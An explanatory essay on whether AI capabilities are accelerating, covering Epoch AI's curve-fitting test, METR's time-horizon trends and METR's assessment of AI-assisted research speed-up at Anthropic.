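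Measuring monthly instead of quarterly wouldn't help much. It would triple the number of data points, but each would show only a third of the difference, so the analyst would need three times as many. Other evidence can help the analyst distinguish a burst from lasting acceleration sooner. In the NanoGPT speedrun, knowing that new contestants had joined was a better guide to the burst of autumn 2025 than the record dates alone.

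The recent rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index presents the same problem. The jump model with steady computation gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points a quarter, which puts the gain from March to November 2026 at 1.8 standard deviations above the usual pace. That would be fairly unusual in a period chosen beforehand, but it is weak evidence of a new trend when the period ends with a record.

The starting date can matter as much as the end date. The best score on FrontierMath was 2 percent just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and 24 percent just after. It was 40.7 percent a year later and 94 percent by September 2026. If we convert these scores to ability with the S-curve formula, progress was five times as fast in 2026 as in 2025 when we start measuring just after the o3 announcement, but only 1.2 times as fast when we start just before it.

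### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A better approach is to check which trend best predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. A curve that bends sharply to match a burst will fit past scores well but predict poorly in the quieter months afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks.

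For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One of the eight had two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated this. It judged accuracy mainly by the error over the following six months.

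More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated the test with four versions of each dataset, including one that used a straight line to fill in the days between records. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve performed best.

Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the two-line model predicted best. Reasoning models started above the old trend and their scores then rose two to three times as fast, so the best description of the data includes both a one-time gain and a steeper slope. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the test how fast future progress will be.

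WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on tasks like that, which might explain why the pace didn't change. But the data include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone unnoticed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also fits one curve to results from June 2023 to February 2026, but it uses the same benchmark, so it adds little independent support.

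The agreement between the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover many of the same models and concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily and companies have trained their models hardest. A burst in those skills would affect all three. Epoch AI also knew when reasoning models had appeared before it chose to give them a separate line. The test makes a change of pace in these skills likely, but doesn't establish one in everything AI can do.

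### The pace of METR's time horizons since 2024

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the original data the longest horizon grew smoothly from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, or increasing 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the pace since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

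That post predicts that the faster pace will be temporary and will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of spending on computation. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a company's computing budget. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 percent, but a second tenfold increase raises the total by another 83 percent. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The horizon would keep the gain from the period of rapid growth but return to its old growth rate.

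In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr doubts that reinforcement learning caused most of the change. Companies increasingly train models on tasks like the ones METR uses, because training and testing both need answers that are easy to check. Measured progress would then be real but narrower than it looks. Some of the harder tasks also let a model check its own score repeatedly, which favors AI. And with only about 20 effective data points, the change could partly be luck, though each new model on the faster trend makes that less plausible.

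Forecasters who expected the slower pace to return have underestimated progress this year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes predictions for 2026 that already seemed much too low a month later. The longest measured time horizon had been about five hours, and at the slower pace it would have reached a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

Individual estimates of a model's time horizon are too uncertain to show a change of pace quickly. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was 2.3 times the central estimate. If two horizons start out equal and one grows tenfold a year while the other grows 3.3-fold, they take nine months to differ by that much. The estimates for the hardest tasks are even weaker, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

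The test is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is further from saturating, and it allows a rough check on whether the faster pace was a one-time gain from reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier, and that gain includes the jump from the first reasoning models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points more than GPT-5 after another 15 months. Progress was therefore about as fast after the switch to reasoning models (19 points a year) as during it (17 points a year). If the faster pace had been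 a one-time gain, it should have slowed by now.

Progress could still slow in 2027. A second one-time gain may have followed the first, and we couldn't distinguish that from lasting acceleration by the scores alone until such gains ran out.

### Faster research inside Anthropic

If AI is speeding up its own development, the faster pace is more likely to last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening, with unusually deep access to the company. The main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

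Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, but it said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of overall progress. Better methods supply only part of that progress, so if computation grows at its usual pace, methods must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

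Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation stays the same, making methods improve x times as fast takes x² times as much work, so a speedup of two to three times takes 4 to 9 times as much. Improvements also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the factor is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

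These numbers agree well, but the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. With the growth rates used earlier, 4.1-fold a year for computation and 2.8-fold for methods, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would require about 3 times as much work, and a speed-up of 3 times would require about 33 times as much. Both are within METR's range. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them.

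Cotra expects the effect to compound as better models speed up the work on their successors. If that happens, the pace would keep rising, and forecasts that assumed a return to the old trend would fall further behind every quarter. But the same argument implies that AI must help more and more just to keep the pace constant, because improvements keep getting harder to find. If a company's models stopped improving, its research would slow down again.

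Gains on benchmarks may also overstate how quickly AI is getting better at real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. joelbkr argues that AI can be much weaker at some kinds of work while improving at a similar rate, so a constant gap would be compatible with rapid progress. The more serious problem is that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. But four months is a short record, and a dry spell could produce the same slow growth.

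Anthropic's faster pace may also partly reflect one company's good year. If the pace of progress has doubled across all companies, the public index should now rise by about 7 points a quarter instead of 3.5. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points, telling these two rates apart would take four more quarters, so the public scores should give a fairly reliable answer by late 2027.
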